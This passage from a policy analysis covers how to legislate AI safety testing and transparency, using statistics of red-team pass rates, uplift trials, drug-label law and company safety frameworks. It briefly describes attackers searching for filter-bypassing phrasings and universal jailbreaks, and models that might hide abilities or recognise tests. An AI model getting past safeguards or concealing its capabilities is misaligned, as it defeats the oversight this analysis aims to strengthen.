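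Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

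Models of that generation already outscored experts on written biology benchmarks. A regulator's test of 500 written questions might therefore have flagged them as dangerous, although the laboratory trial found at most a modest effect. Novices may not know what to ask or recognize when an answer is wrong, and reading about sterile technique doesn't make them skilled at it. The trial is also limited as evidence of safety because its participants had only four hours of training in using the models. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

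The trial was also too small. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but at the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard approximation, an 80% chance would require about 315 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had. Even this trial took about 22,600 hours of participants' time, and its results came out six months after it ended, when the developers had already released newer models. A law could hardly require such a trial before every release, but it could require one once a year or after a large jump in capability.

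If a rule requires a trial to show "no significant increase" in novices' success, a smaller trial is easier to pass, because ten people in each group will almost never produce a significant difference. A better rule would require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that the model multiplies success by less than a stated factor. With a factor of two, this trial would pass the first rule and fail the second, because its main result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a 2.62-fold increase.

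### How many clean attempts a pass takes

Safeguards are easier to put a number on, because testers can count how often they fail. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 attempts without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 100, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

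Most public tests of harmful requests are too small to verify very low failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, but none can show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

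Requiring a perfect result also treats good developers harshly. Suppose a model fails once in 5,000 attempts, which is five times better than the rule demands. It will still fail at least once in a 3,000-attempt test about 45% of the time. A larger test can allow for some failures:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Attempts needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
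| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
| 4 | 9.2/n | about 9,150 |

If the rule allows up to four failures in 10,000 attempts, the same model passes about 95% of the time, while a model that fails once in a thousand attempts passes only 3% of the time. Automated attempts are cheap, so the larger test is probably worth running. The law should fix the number of attempts in advance, since a developer could otherwise keep testing until the results looked good.

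The permitted success rate should depend on how many attempts people will make. At one success per thousand, a million attempts a year produce about a thousand successes. The number of questions also matters when only rare ones draw out a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) derives the chance that a model in use will receive at least one such question. If they make up a share q of all questions, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n for n questions. With q at 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including one, but a million questions from users will almost certainly include one.

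Statistical forecasts can help a little. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses between 100 and 1,000 test questions to forecast a model's behavior across as many as 90,000 questions in use. Even with 1,000 test questions, its better method's estimates of the worst-case risk were typically off by a factor of three or more. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer, but a fine should require more reliable evidence.

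The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. A model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that asking a small Llama model a question once gave the same verdict as asking it 20 times for only 92.5% of questions. Repeating questions is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace asking different ones. If testers ask a model 30 questions 100 times each and get 3,000 clean answers, they have learned a lot about those 30 questions. But they have only 30 clean trials from the full range of questions people might ask, which show only that fewer than about one question in ten is a problem.

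### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound holds only if the people using the model behave like the people who tested it, and someone who wants a weapon doesn't pick questions at random. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a filter. A random test of 3,000 phrasings will find no failures 97% of the time, and the developer can truthfully report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If somebody then searches for a week, finds the phrasing and posts it on a forum, the failure rate will be close to 100% for everyone who copies it.

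More random attempts won't solve this, because they don't reproduce how an attacker learns from each refusal. Britain's AI Security Institute has already found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it has tested, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

A rule can instead specify how much effort testers must make. It might require that ten skilled testers, each with 100 hours and full knowledge of how the safeguards work, fail to find a universal jailbreak. The result gives some indication of how much effort an attack takes, though not the probability of misuse. Officials can compare that effort between developers if the testers are about equally good. The result is no longer valid once somebody publishes a better attack. The 3,000-attempt test is still useful as an easy first check, since a model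 that fails against familiar attacks is unlikely to resist new ones.

### One protocol or the best current methods

The law can prescribe one test protocol for every developer, with the same questions, prompts, number of attempts and scoring, or it can require each developer to use the best methods available at the time. A single protocol lets officials compare results across companies and years, but it becomes outdated, and developers can train their models to do well on it.

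Ageing is well documented. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its apparent ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores:

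index = exp(−R²), where R = (top score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

If the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.70, which they class as high saturation. This result depends on their decision to treat the 10,000 questions as only 100, so that the benchmark's size doesn't dominate the result. With all 10,000 counted, the same two-point gap would be highly significant and the index would be almost zero. Changing this assumption moved most of the 60 benchmarks into a different category but hardly changed their order. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more secure than the figure of nearly half.

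Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. A low score on a hard test can help rule out a danger. Once every new model scores above 90%, officials can't use the test to rule out the danger or to judge whether the latest model is slightly or vastly more dangerous than the one before.

Keeping the questions secret should make it harder to train for the test. CAISSI (until recently CAISI), the AI testing unit of the American standards agency NIST, worked with the company Scale AI on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 questions that models have not seen, and quotes a Scale executive as saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Akhtar and colleagues found that private questions made little difference to saturation, but only four of their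 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Secrecy also can't stop models from getting better at chemistry.

The best models scored about 67% on DualChem's 600 questions. Chance alone puts a margin of error of nearly four points on either side of that score, so a pass mark of 65% could not separate a model just above it from one just below. The rule therefore has to specify whether a model passes when its margin of error includes the pass mark.

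A duty to use the best current methods does not become outdated, because developers replace a test when it stops being informative. But their results soon become impossible to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected results from the leading developers and found that they counted different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic gave the model 30 attempts at each task, and Google gave it between 5 and 30, depending on difficulty. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 23% chance of solving it within five attempts and a 79% chance within 30, so two companies could test the same model honestly and publish these two different figures.

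A test method can be partly fixed and partly flexible. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments' evaluation bodies, separates how testers score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may need to vary if the aim is to learn what a model can do.

A statute could build on this distinction:

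1. The developer runs the regulator's reference test exactly as published, apart from the secret questions, and reports the score.
2. It then tries to get a better result on the same tasks with the best prompts, tools and extra training it knows of, and reports the score, the method and the number of attempts.
3. The pass level applies to the worse of the two results from the point of view of safety.
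4. The regulator replaces the reference test when it can no longer separate the leading models, and has developers run the old and new tests side by side once.

The first step allows comparison, and the second makes it less likely that a developer will miss what its model can do. If a model scores 92% on the old test and 55% on the new one, officials can roughly connect the two scales. The developer would still have a reason not to try hard at the second step, so someone outside the company would need to repeat some of the work.

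### What governments have agreed on so far

Governments have made most progress on tests that a computer can run and mark. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set out draft voluntary practices and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The international network built its guidance on that draft in July. The guidance covers how to define what a test measures, check for saturation and record changes to the protocol. It leaves out the tests that a law on catastrophic risk would need most: tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people.

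Work on the missing kinds is under way. In November 2026, NIST released a draft on measuring how much AI helps people, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the British institute published guidance on those gaps in October. In November 2024, AISI released dozens of evaluations as open-source software and reported on a Claude model that it had tested jointly with its American counterpart before the model's release.

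NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), by contrast, proposes a four-stage method that each organisation uses to design an assessment for its own purposes, rather than one uniform test. This makes sense for a hospital choosing software, but two developers using it might not produce comparable results. A legislature could refer to the NIST and network documents for good practice in running a test, but could not yet take a pass level from them.

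The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There are good reasons to hide test questions, but it is much harder to justify hiding what a test measures and what counts as passing, because then developers can't prepare and nobody else can judge whether the passing level is too low.

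### What should follow from failing

"Failing" means different things for different tests. If a safeguard fails, the developer can fix it and test it again. A model found to have a dangerous capability may be working as intended, and the usual response is to require stronger protection. Most company policies work this way. Of the 12 that METR compared, all describe protections for deployed models, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

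The more severe the consequence of a test result, the more accurate the test should be. A fairly crude test can justify requiring safeguards, because unnecessary ones will annoy some biologists but can be removed later. Blocking a release for months does far more harm if the test is wrong. A duty on biological misuse could therefore have two stages. A model that scores above a set level on the reference test would count as dangerous, and its developer would have to apply the required safeguards. A developer that disagreed could pay for a laboratory trial and drop the safeguards if the trial showed, with 95% confidence, that the model gave novices less than the stated amount of help. In the meantime, the developer could release the model with the required safeguards, as it could while awaiting approval for an alternative safeguard.

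This arrangement also keeps the safeguards in place when a trial is inconclusive, as the one in 2025 was. Without such a default, the developer and the regulator could each cite the same result in their own favour.

The written test would do little to distinguish among the strongest models, because models were already beating experts on such questions in 2025 and nearly every new frontier model would exceed the test's threshold. It would mainly exempt weaker models from the presumption of danger. The strongest models would be presumed dangerous from the start, and their safeguards would have to pass a separate test before release.

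## Writing transparency requirements: evidence from drug labels

The public sees a model's test results only as its developer presents them, so a transparency rule has to settle how much of the presentation the developer may choose. American rules for drug labels give some manufacturers of a drug more choice than others. All of them must use the same format, but the company that introduced the drug may strengthen the warnings on its own, while companies that make copies of the drug must also copy its label.

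### One format, two duties

A drug's label here means the document that tells doctors how to prescribe it, which often runs to dozens of pages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the current format in 2006. Each label opens with about half a page of highlights, followed by a table of contents and up to 17 numbered sections. Reasons not to take the drug come in section 4, warnings in section 5 and side effects in section 6. The most serious dangers go in a box near the top. Companies can't change this order, which makes the format a fixed standard.

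Companies usually need the FDA's approval before they change the content of a drug's label. But a brand-name maker that learns of a new danger may strengthen a warning as soon as it sends the FDA the new text, though the FDA can later reject the change. The company may not weaken a warning this way, so the approved text works as a floor. A generic maker's label has to match the brand's, so a generic maker that learns of a danger can only ask the FDA to change the label for everyone.

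Three Supreme Court cases show what this difference means for injured patients:

- **Wyeth v. Levine (2009).** A clinic in Vermont injected Diana Levine with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, by a method that let it reach an artery. She developed gangrene and lost her forearm. The label mentioned the danger but did not rule out the method. The Court upheld a jury award of about $6.7 million, because Wyeth could have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA.
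- **PLIVA v. Mensing (2011).** Two women developed a movement disorder after long use of generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug. The Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue the makers over a weak warning, because federal law forbade those companies to change it.
- **Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett (2013).** A generic painkiller caused a reaction that destroyed more than half of Karen Bartlett's skin, and a jury awarded her $21 million. The Court threw the award out, again 5–4. It rejected the argument that the maker could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug.

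A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispenses the brand-name drug or a generic, and about nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics. The majority in *Mensing* conceded that this made little sense from the patients' point of view.

The FDA had tried to block suits against brand-name makers too. The preamble to its 2006 format rule described approved labels as both a floor and a ceiling. Gilman's *Presidents, Preemption, and the States* treats this as part of a wider practice under President George W. Bush, whose agencies regularly wrote preemption into federal regulations. The Court gave the preamble no weight in *Levine*. Two months later, President Obama told agencies to remove preemption language unless they had a sufficient legal basis for it.

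A company can still use Wyeth's defence if the FDA would have refused the stronger warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court held that judges rather than juries decide this question. The company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the warning.

In November 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic drug makers strengthen warnings as brand-name makers do, which would have meant that two labels for the same drug could differ for a while. The agency put the net cost at no more than about $26,000 a year. A study for the generic industry put it at $4 billion, mostly because of lawsuits, which the FDA had not counted. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018.

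In June 2026 the Court decided a similar dispute about pesticides in the manufacturer's favour. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million because the label on Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup had no cancer warning. The Court ruled 7–2 that federal pesticide law bars state failure-to-warn claims when the EPA has approved a label without requiring the warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The majority did not follow the usual ideological lines (The Regulatory Review, *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme*, 2026).

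*Monsanto v. Durnell* came out differently from *Levine* mainly because pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, while the law on prescription drugs has no such clause. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which are covered by similar clauses. If Congress put these words into a frontier AI law and had officials approve each model report, a court might well decide that a developer owed the public no warning beyond the approved text. A developer would have a weaker argument if no official approved its reports, as under SB 53.

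### How the warnings changed

Serious dangers often become known long after a drug goes on sale. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety announcement, and the first of these came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 53 drugs that gained a boxed warning between 2008 and early 2013, after generic versions had entered the market. Generic makers could not have added any of these warnings themselves, even where they sold most of the pills.

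Brand-name drug makers are free to warn early but don't always do so. A large trial that ended in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx than among those taking an older drug. Merck added the result to the label in April 2002, after more than a year of negotiation with the FDA, and withdrew Vioxx in 2004. The FDA could not order a company to change a label until Congress gave it that power in 2007. A transparency rule for AI needs a similar power for the regulator if it relies on developers to report unfavorable findings voluntarily.

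The duty to copy did not reliably produce identical labels either. Duke, Friedlin and Li (2013) compared the side effects listed on different makers' labels for the same drug and found discrepancies for 68% of drugs with more than one maker. Most were small, but in about 9% of cases the labels differed by more than ten side effects. Computers can easily compare documents, so a regulator has little excuse for allowing such discrepancies.

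This evidence doesn't show how much faster warnings would appear if every maker could add them. The law requires generic labels to match the brand's, so researchers have no independent group to compare. The cases do show that warnings can come late either because a generic maker isn't allowed to add them or because a brand-name maker has no reason to.

The main argument against letting companies add warnings is over-warning. A company that fears lawsuits may list every complaint anyone has reported, which makes the serious dangers hard to find among the trivial ones. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) examined 5,602 labels and found an average of about 70 side effects per label, with 525 on one. Fear of lawsuits is only one possible reason, since clinical trials also record many minor complaints. The FDA tries to limit the problem by requiring reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm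 before a company adds a warning.

A prominent warning can also frighten people away from something useful. After the FDA warned in 2003 and 2004 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, Lu and colleagues (2014) found that adolescents' use of the drugs fell by 31% relative to the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, their measure of suicide attempts, rose by 22%. Critics disputed that measure, and deaths by suicide did not change. The study is suggestive, but other events in those years may have contributed to these changes.

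### What a standard table can teach

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested a much shorter fixed format in two randomised trials with about 450 adults in total. Their "drug facts box" is a one-page table of what happened to people who took a drug and people who didn't. Participants read real advertisements for two drugs, with either the usual page of small print or the box in its place. One trial used advertisements for heartburn drugs, and the other used advertisements for drugs that prevent heart disease.

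| Result | With the box | With the usual small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the two had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Would choose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Gave the correct size of a cholesterol drug's benefit | 72% | 9% |

Most people in the second group overestimated the cholesterol drug's benefit, many by a factor of ten or more. These differences are very large for a change of format. But the trials measured what people understood just after reading and did not track their health. The researchers also filled in the boxes themselves, using good clinical trials, whereas a manufacturer would have more reason to choose flattering figures.

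A later trial by Schwartz and Woloshin (2011), with nearly 3,000 people, found that warnings about missing evidence can change which drug people choose. Participants chose between a cholesterol drug with a proven effect on heart attacks and one that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. A short explanation of the difference raised the share choosing the proven drug from 59% to 71%.

The official format often leaves such facts out. *Lost in Transmission* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2009) gives the example of the sleeping pill Lunesta. In the largest and longest trial, patients taking it fell asleep about 15 minutes sooner than those on a placebo and slept about 37 minutes longer, but on average they still had insomnia. FDA reviewers knew this, but the label, which had every section in its proper place, described the drug only as better than a placebo.

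### Thin and full AI frameworks

AI developers have no common format for their safety documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the main ones, using the EU Code's measures as common headings, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each given theirs a different title. SB 53 makes such comparisons easier by requiring ten topics, but it sets no minimum for what a company writes under each.

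The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) from Elon Musk's company xAI is dated 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI replaced it on 30 June with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Tests | Names four for biology, chemistry and hacking, and one for honesty | Refers to "a set of benchmarks" without naming any |
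| Limit on biological and chemical misuse | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | The company judges the risk "acceptable" |
| Limit on dishonesty | Below 1 in 2 on the named test | None |
| Timing of assessments | Before major new abilities, and after incidents | A full assessment at least once a year, with smaller ones as needed |

The June version covers more risks and follows the EU Code's terms and structure, so readers can more easily find the matching passages in another company's document. It also commits xAI to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable. But it drops the earlier limits, so outsiders can no longer check whether the company keeps to them.

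Those limits were weak. If each attempt were independent, a model that answers one restricted question in twenty would answer more than half of the people who tried 14 times. The honesty limit allowed a model to lie in 49% of cases. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised the same limit in an earlier version, arguing that the honesty test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Dropping such numbers may have done little harm to safety. But critics could attack the old limits because xAI had published them, and a company that notices this may conclude that being vague is safer for the company.

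More detailed frameworks give critics more to check. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "critical" level of AI self-improvement. One way a model can reach it is by causing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. "A generation's worth" is open to interpretation, but someone with the company's records could make a serious case that a model had or had not reached the level.

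Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies the company's framework to particular models. It breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and lists ways the argument could fail. For instance, models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or might recognise tests more often than it believes. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the claim that fails.

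SB 53 cannot force xAI to publish anything comparable. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called xAI's framework "barebones" just over five months after the law took effect, when the more specific December version was probably still current. Bullock thinks the law's light touch is good overall, but wants officials to have rulemaking power, such as the power over "minimum quality" in the June federal draft.

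The fuller frameworks have large gaps too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. No company scored above 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached about 52%. A rule requiring everyone to match the best current framework would raise standards a good deal but still leave out much of what those industries do.

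The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by university researchers, looks more broadly at whether developers disclose each of 100 items about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had made the criteria harder and added several secretive companies, so the drop exaggerates any real decline. The edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law helped.

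A fixed list of 100 items makes companies easy to rank. But the index gives a point for disclosing information whether it is favorable or unfavorable, so IBM's score of 95 isn't evidence that its models are safer than other companies' models.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report also shows how a long and detailed document can mislead on a single important point. The company's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, since models that help build their successors could leave less time to notice dangers. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

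Anthropic's public report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added a central estimate of just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

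The evaluation group METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

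The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but saying "not yet" rather than "plausibly yes" matters because it implies that the company knows which side of the line it is on. METR itself could not be sure. By October, most of its team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to speed up. This is a difficulty for transparency laws, since the same details may help both a safety researcher and a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary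 to get a report at all.

Anthropic deserves some credit, since the public knows about the discrepancy only because the company let an outsider compare the two versions. METR (2026) had already found another problem in a review published in May, which concluded that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

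Anthropic soon changed its position on the threshold. In early November it told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Investors can sue companies over misleading statements in such filings, which may have encouraged plainer language, although METR had also published its findings five days before the amended filing.

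### What a form can and cannot secure

A common format can help make reports comparable, because readers know where to look and will notice an empty box more easily than a missing paragraph in a 186-page report. But the numbers in the boxes must also mean the same thing in every report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the related point that the "comparable transparency reports" in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not spell out.

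Two invented developers with equally capable models show what can go wrong:

| Line of the form | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the regulator's reference test | 71% | 70% |
| Best score by any method | 73% | 88% |
| Staff hours spent trying to raise it | 40 | 900 |
| Has the model crossed the danger threshold? | No | Cannot rule it out |

If the form had only the second and fourth lines, B would look more dangerous because it searched harder. The other lines show that A hardly tried. But a reader still can't tell whether A really spent 40 hours, or whether its staff privately believe the answer to the last question is yes. A company's honesty about these things depends on whether someone else can see the evidence and whether the company loses anything by hiding it.

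### A fixed core with freedom to add

A legislature could combine the useful parts of the two drug-label regimes in a duty like this:

1. **Core.** "The developer must publish a summary of no more than two pages on the regulator's form." The form asks for test scores and testing effort, as in the example above. It also covers models that only the company's employees use, since a model can speed up research or cause harm before its public release.
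2. **Thresholds.** "For each threshold in its framework, the developer must give its best estimate, the plausible range, and one of three answers: crossed, not crossed, or cannot rule out." It must also state the most important thing it does not know.
3. **Additions.** "The developer may add any evidence or warning outside the summary without approval." A company that builds a product on someone else's model may do the same, so that nobody has to repeat a warning they know to be inadequate, as generic drug makers do.
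4. **Changes.** "The developer may strengthen a warning or commitment at once. It must give 30 days' public notice before weakening or removing one, and list the change at the top of the summary."
5. **Consistency.** "The public version may omit evidence, but may not state a conclusion with more confidence than the developer's internal version. The developer must mark each conclusion that depends on omitted evidence."
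6. **Protection.** "Completing the form is no defence to a claim that the developer failed to warn, unless it gave the regulator all the relevant evidence and the regulator rejected the warning."

The two-page limit is meant to prevent over-warning. Developers can put everything else in an appendix for specialists. METR has already drafted much of what a longer template would need. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) combines sample wording with blanks for a developer to fill in. The framework draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, though METR doesn't present it as the state of the art.

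Under the fourth clause, xAI would have had to announce in advance that it was removing its two limits. SB 53 lets a company make the change first and explain it afterwards. Advance notice would have let customers, journalists and officials ask why before the limits disappeared, though it would not have stopped xAI from removing them. But a company that must announce every weakened commitment in advance may promise less at the start, so the second clause needs a minimum list of thresholds that every framework must contain.

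The fifth clause would have prevented the wording that METR criticised. Anthropic's internal view was that it plausibly exceeded a factor of two, so its public answer would have had to be "cannot rule out". The company could still have kept the measurements behind that answer from competitors. Staff may stop writing frank estimates in internal reports if those estimates limit what the company can publish. Requiring a best estimate and range for every threshold reduces this risk because someone at the company has to commit to a number, but that number may still be dishonest.

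## Keeping the incentive to find better safety methods

Many of the safety methods that will matter in three years don't exist yet, and a rule affects whether anybody has a reason to look for them. A small model shows how a floor and a mandatory method differ in this respect. Without any law, developers A, B and C would spend 2, 5 and 9 units a year on safety. The model assumes that:

- With existing methods, one unit of spending buys one unit of protection.
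- Officials can measure protection, and every developer obeys the law.
- The floor requires 6 units of protection by any method.
- The mandatory method costs 6 units and gives 6 units of protection. It makes up the whole of a developer's safeguards, so nobody may add to it or replace it.
- When a cheaper method appears, developers that may use it keep their protection the same and save the money.

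| | No rule | Floor of 6 | Mandatory method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's protection | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| B's protection | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C's protection | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Total spending | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Total spending after someone finds equal protection at half the cost | 8 | 10.5 | 18 |

Both rules triple A's protection, which may matter more than anything else in the table if one careless company is enough to cause a catastrophe. The rules differ for C, which must give up a third of its protection under the mandatory method. If the law let C add its own measures, C could stay at 9 under either rule, and the rules would differ only in their effect on new methods.

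Under the floor, A and B each save 3 units a year by switching to the cheaper method, and C saves 4.5, so an inventor could earn up to 10.5 units a year by licensing it to all three. Under the mandatory method, none of them may switch, so the discovery is worth nothing until the regulator changes the rule. If that takes two years and the discovery is out of date by then, it will never be worth anything.

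But the floor gives A and B a reason only to make safety cheaper. They would turn down a method that gave 12 units of protection for 6.5 units of money, because the law requires only 6 and they can already get that for less. C might buy more protection once it becomes cheaper, since its old budget of 9 would now pay for 18. Or C might drop to 6 if its customers came to think obeying the law was enough. The floor would then give no more protection than the mandatory method.

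### Demanding what nobody could yet build

A legislature can also set the floor higher than even the most careful firm has reached. Economists call this technology forcing, and the best-known example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide by 1975 than in 1970, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976 than in 1971. Nobody knew how to build such a car for the mass market. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

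Until then, carmakers had reduced pollution mostly by adjusting their engines. The new limits, especially the one on nitrogen oxides, were too strict for that, so the industry adopted the catalytic converter, which changes pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Converters that treated hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide arrived in 1975. More advanced ones, which also treated nitrogen oxides, came into general use in 1981. Because the Act specified results, firms could try different methods. Honda and Chrysler built engines that burned fuel more cleanly, and Ford and General Motors chose different converter designs.

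The full limits took effect five or six years late. The Act let the head of the EPA suspend them for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* calls this provision a safety valve. Five manufacturers asked for a suspension. The EPA refused in 1972, but a federal court ordered it to reconsider. It did so in April 1973, in *Decision of the Administrator*, and granted the extra year, with weaker interim limits for 1975 and stricter ones for California. In 1977 Congress postponed the full limit on hydrocarbons to 1980 and the others to 1981, and allowed 1.0 gram of nitrogen oxides per mile instead of 0.4.

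The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave think it mattered who could grant delays. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarise their comparison with a rule that required automatic crash protection, such as air bags, in front seats from July 1973. The road-safety agency could postpone that rule itself, while the EPA needed Congress for long delays, so carmakers had more to gain from fighting the safety agency. The crash-protection rule then progressed unevenly. Lee and his co-authors accept that this difference may have played a part, but they suspect that one technology was also harder to develop than the other.

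Patenting of emission controls rose and fell fairly closely with legal pressure. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, found 2,098 successful applications for emission-control patents between 1970 and 1998. The number rose sharply in the early 1970s and fell from the middle of the decade as the deadlines were pushed back. It then stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, when first California and then Congress tightened the limits again. Higher compliance costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, even after adjusting for carmakers' overall patenting. In 1978–81, just after Congress had granted the long delay, the relationship was weakly negative.

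Lee and colleagues measure the pressure on firms by the cost of the devices that carmakers fitted, which depends partly on earlier inventions. Patents also vary greatly in value. But new cars can now remove more than 95% of these pollutants, which supports the conclusion. Ten of the fifteen firms with the most patents were suppliers, such as Engelhard and Corning. A strict requirement on AI safeguards might likewise create customers for companies that build safeguards but not models.

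Technology forcing needs a result that officials can measure, and car exhaust is much easier to measure than most of what worries people about AI. A legislature could demand that safeguards fail ten times less often by 2029, but it could not sensibly demand 90% less deception. Forcing might work better for AI than it did for cars in one respect, because a threat to block new products is easier to believe. A developer that missed a deadline could keep selling its existing model, whereas a carmaker would have had no new cars to sell, and no government wanted to close Ford.

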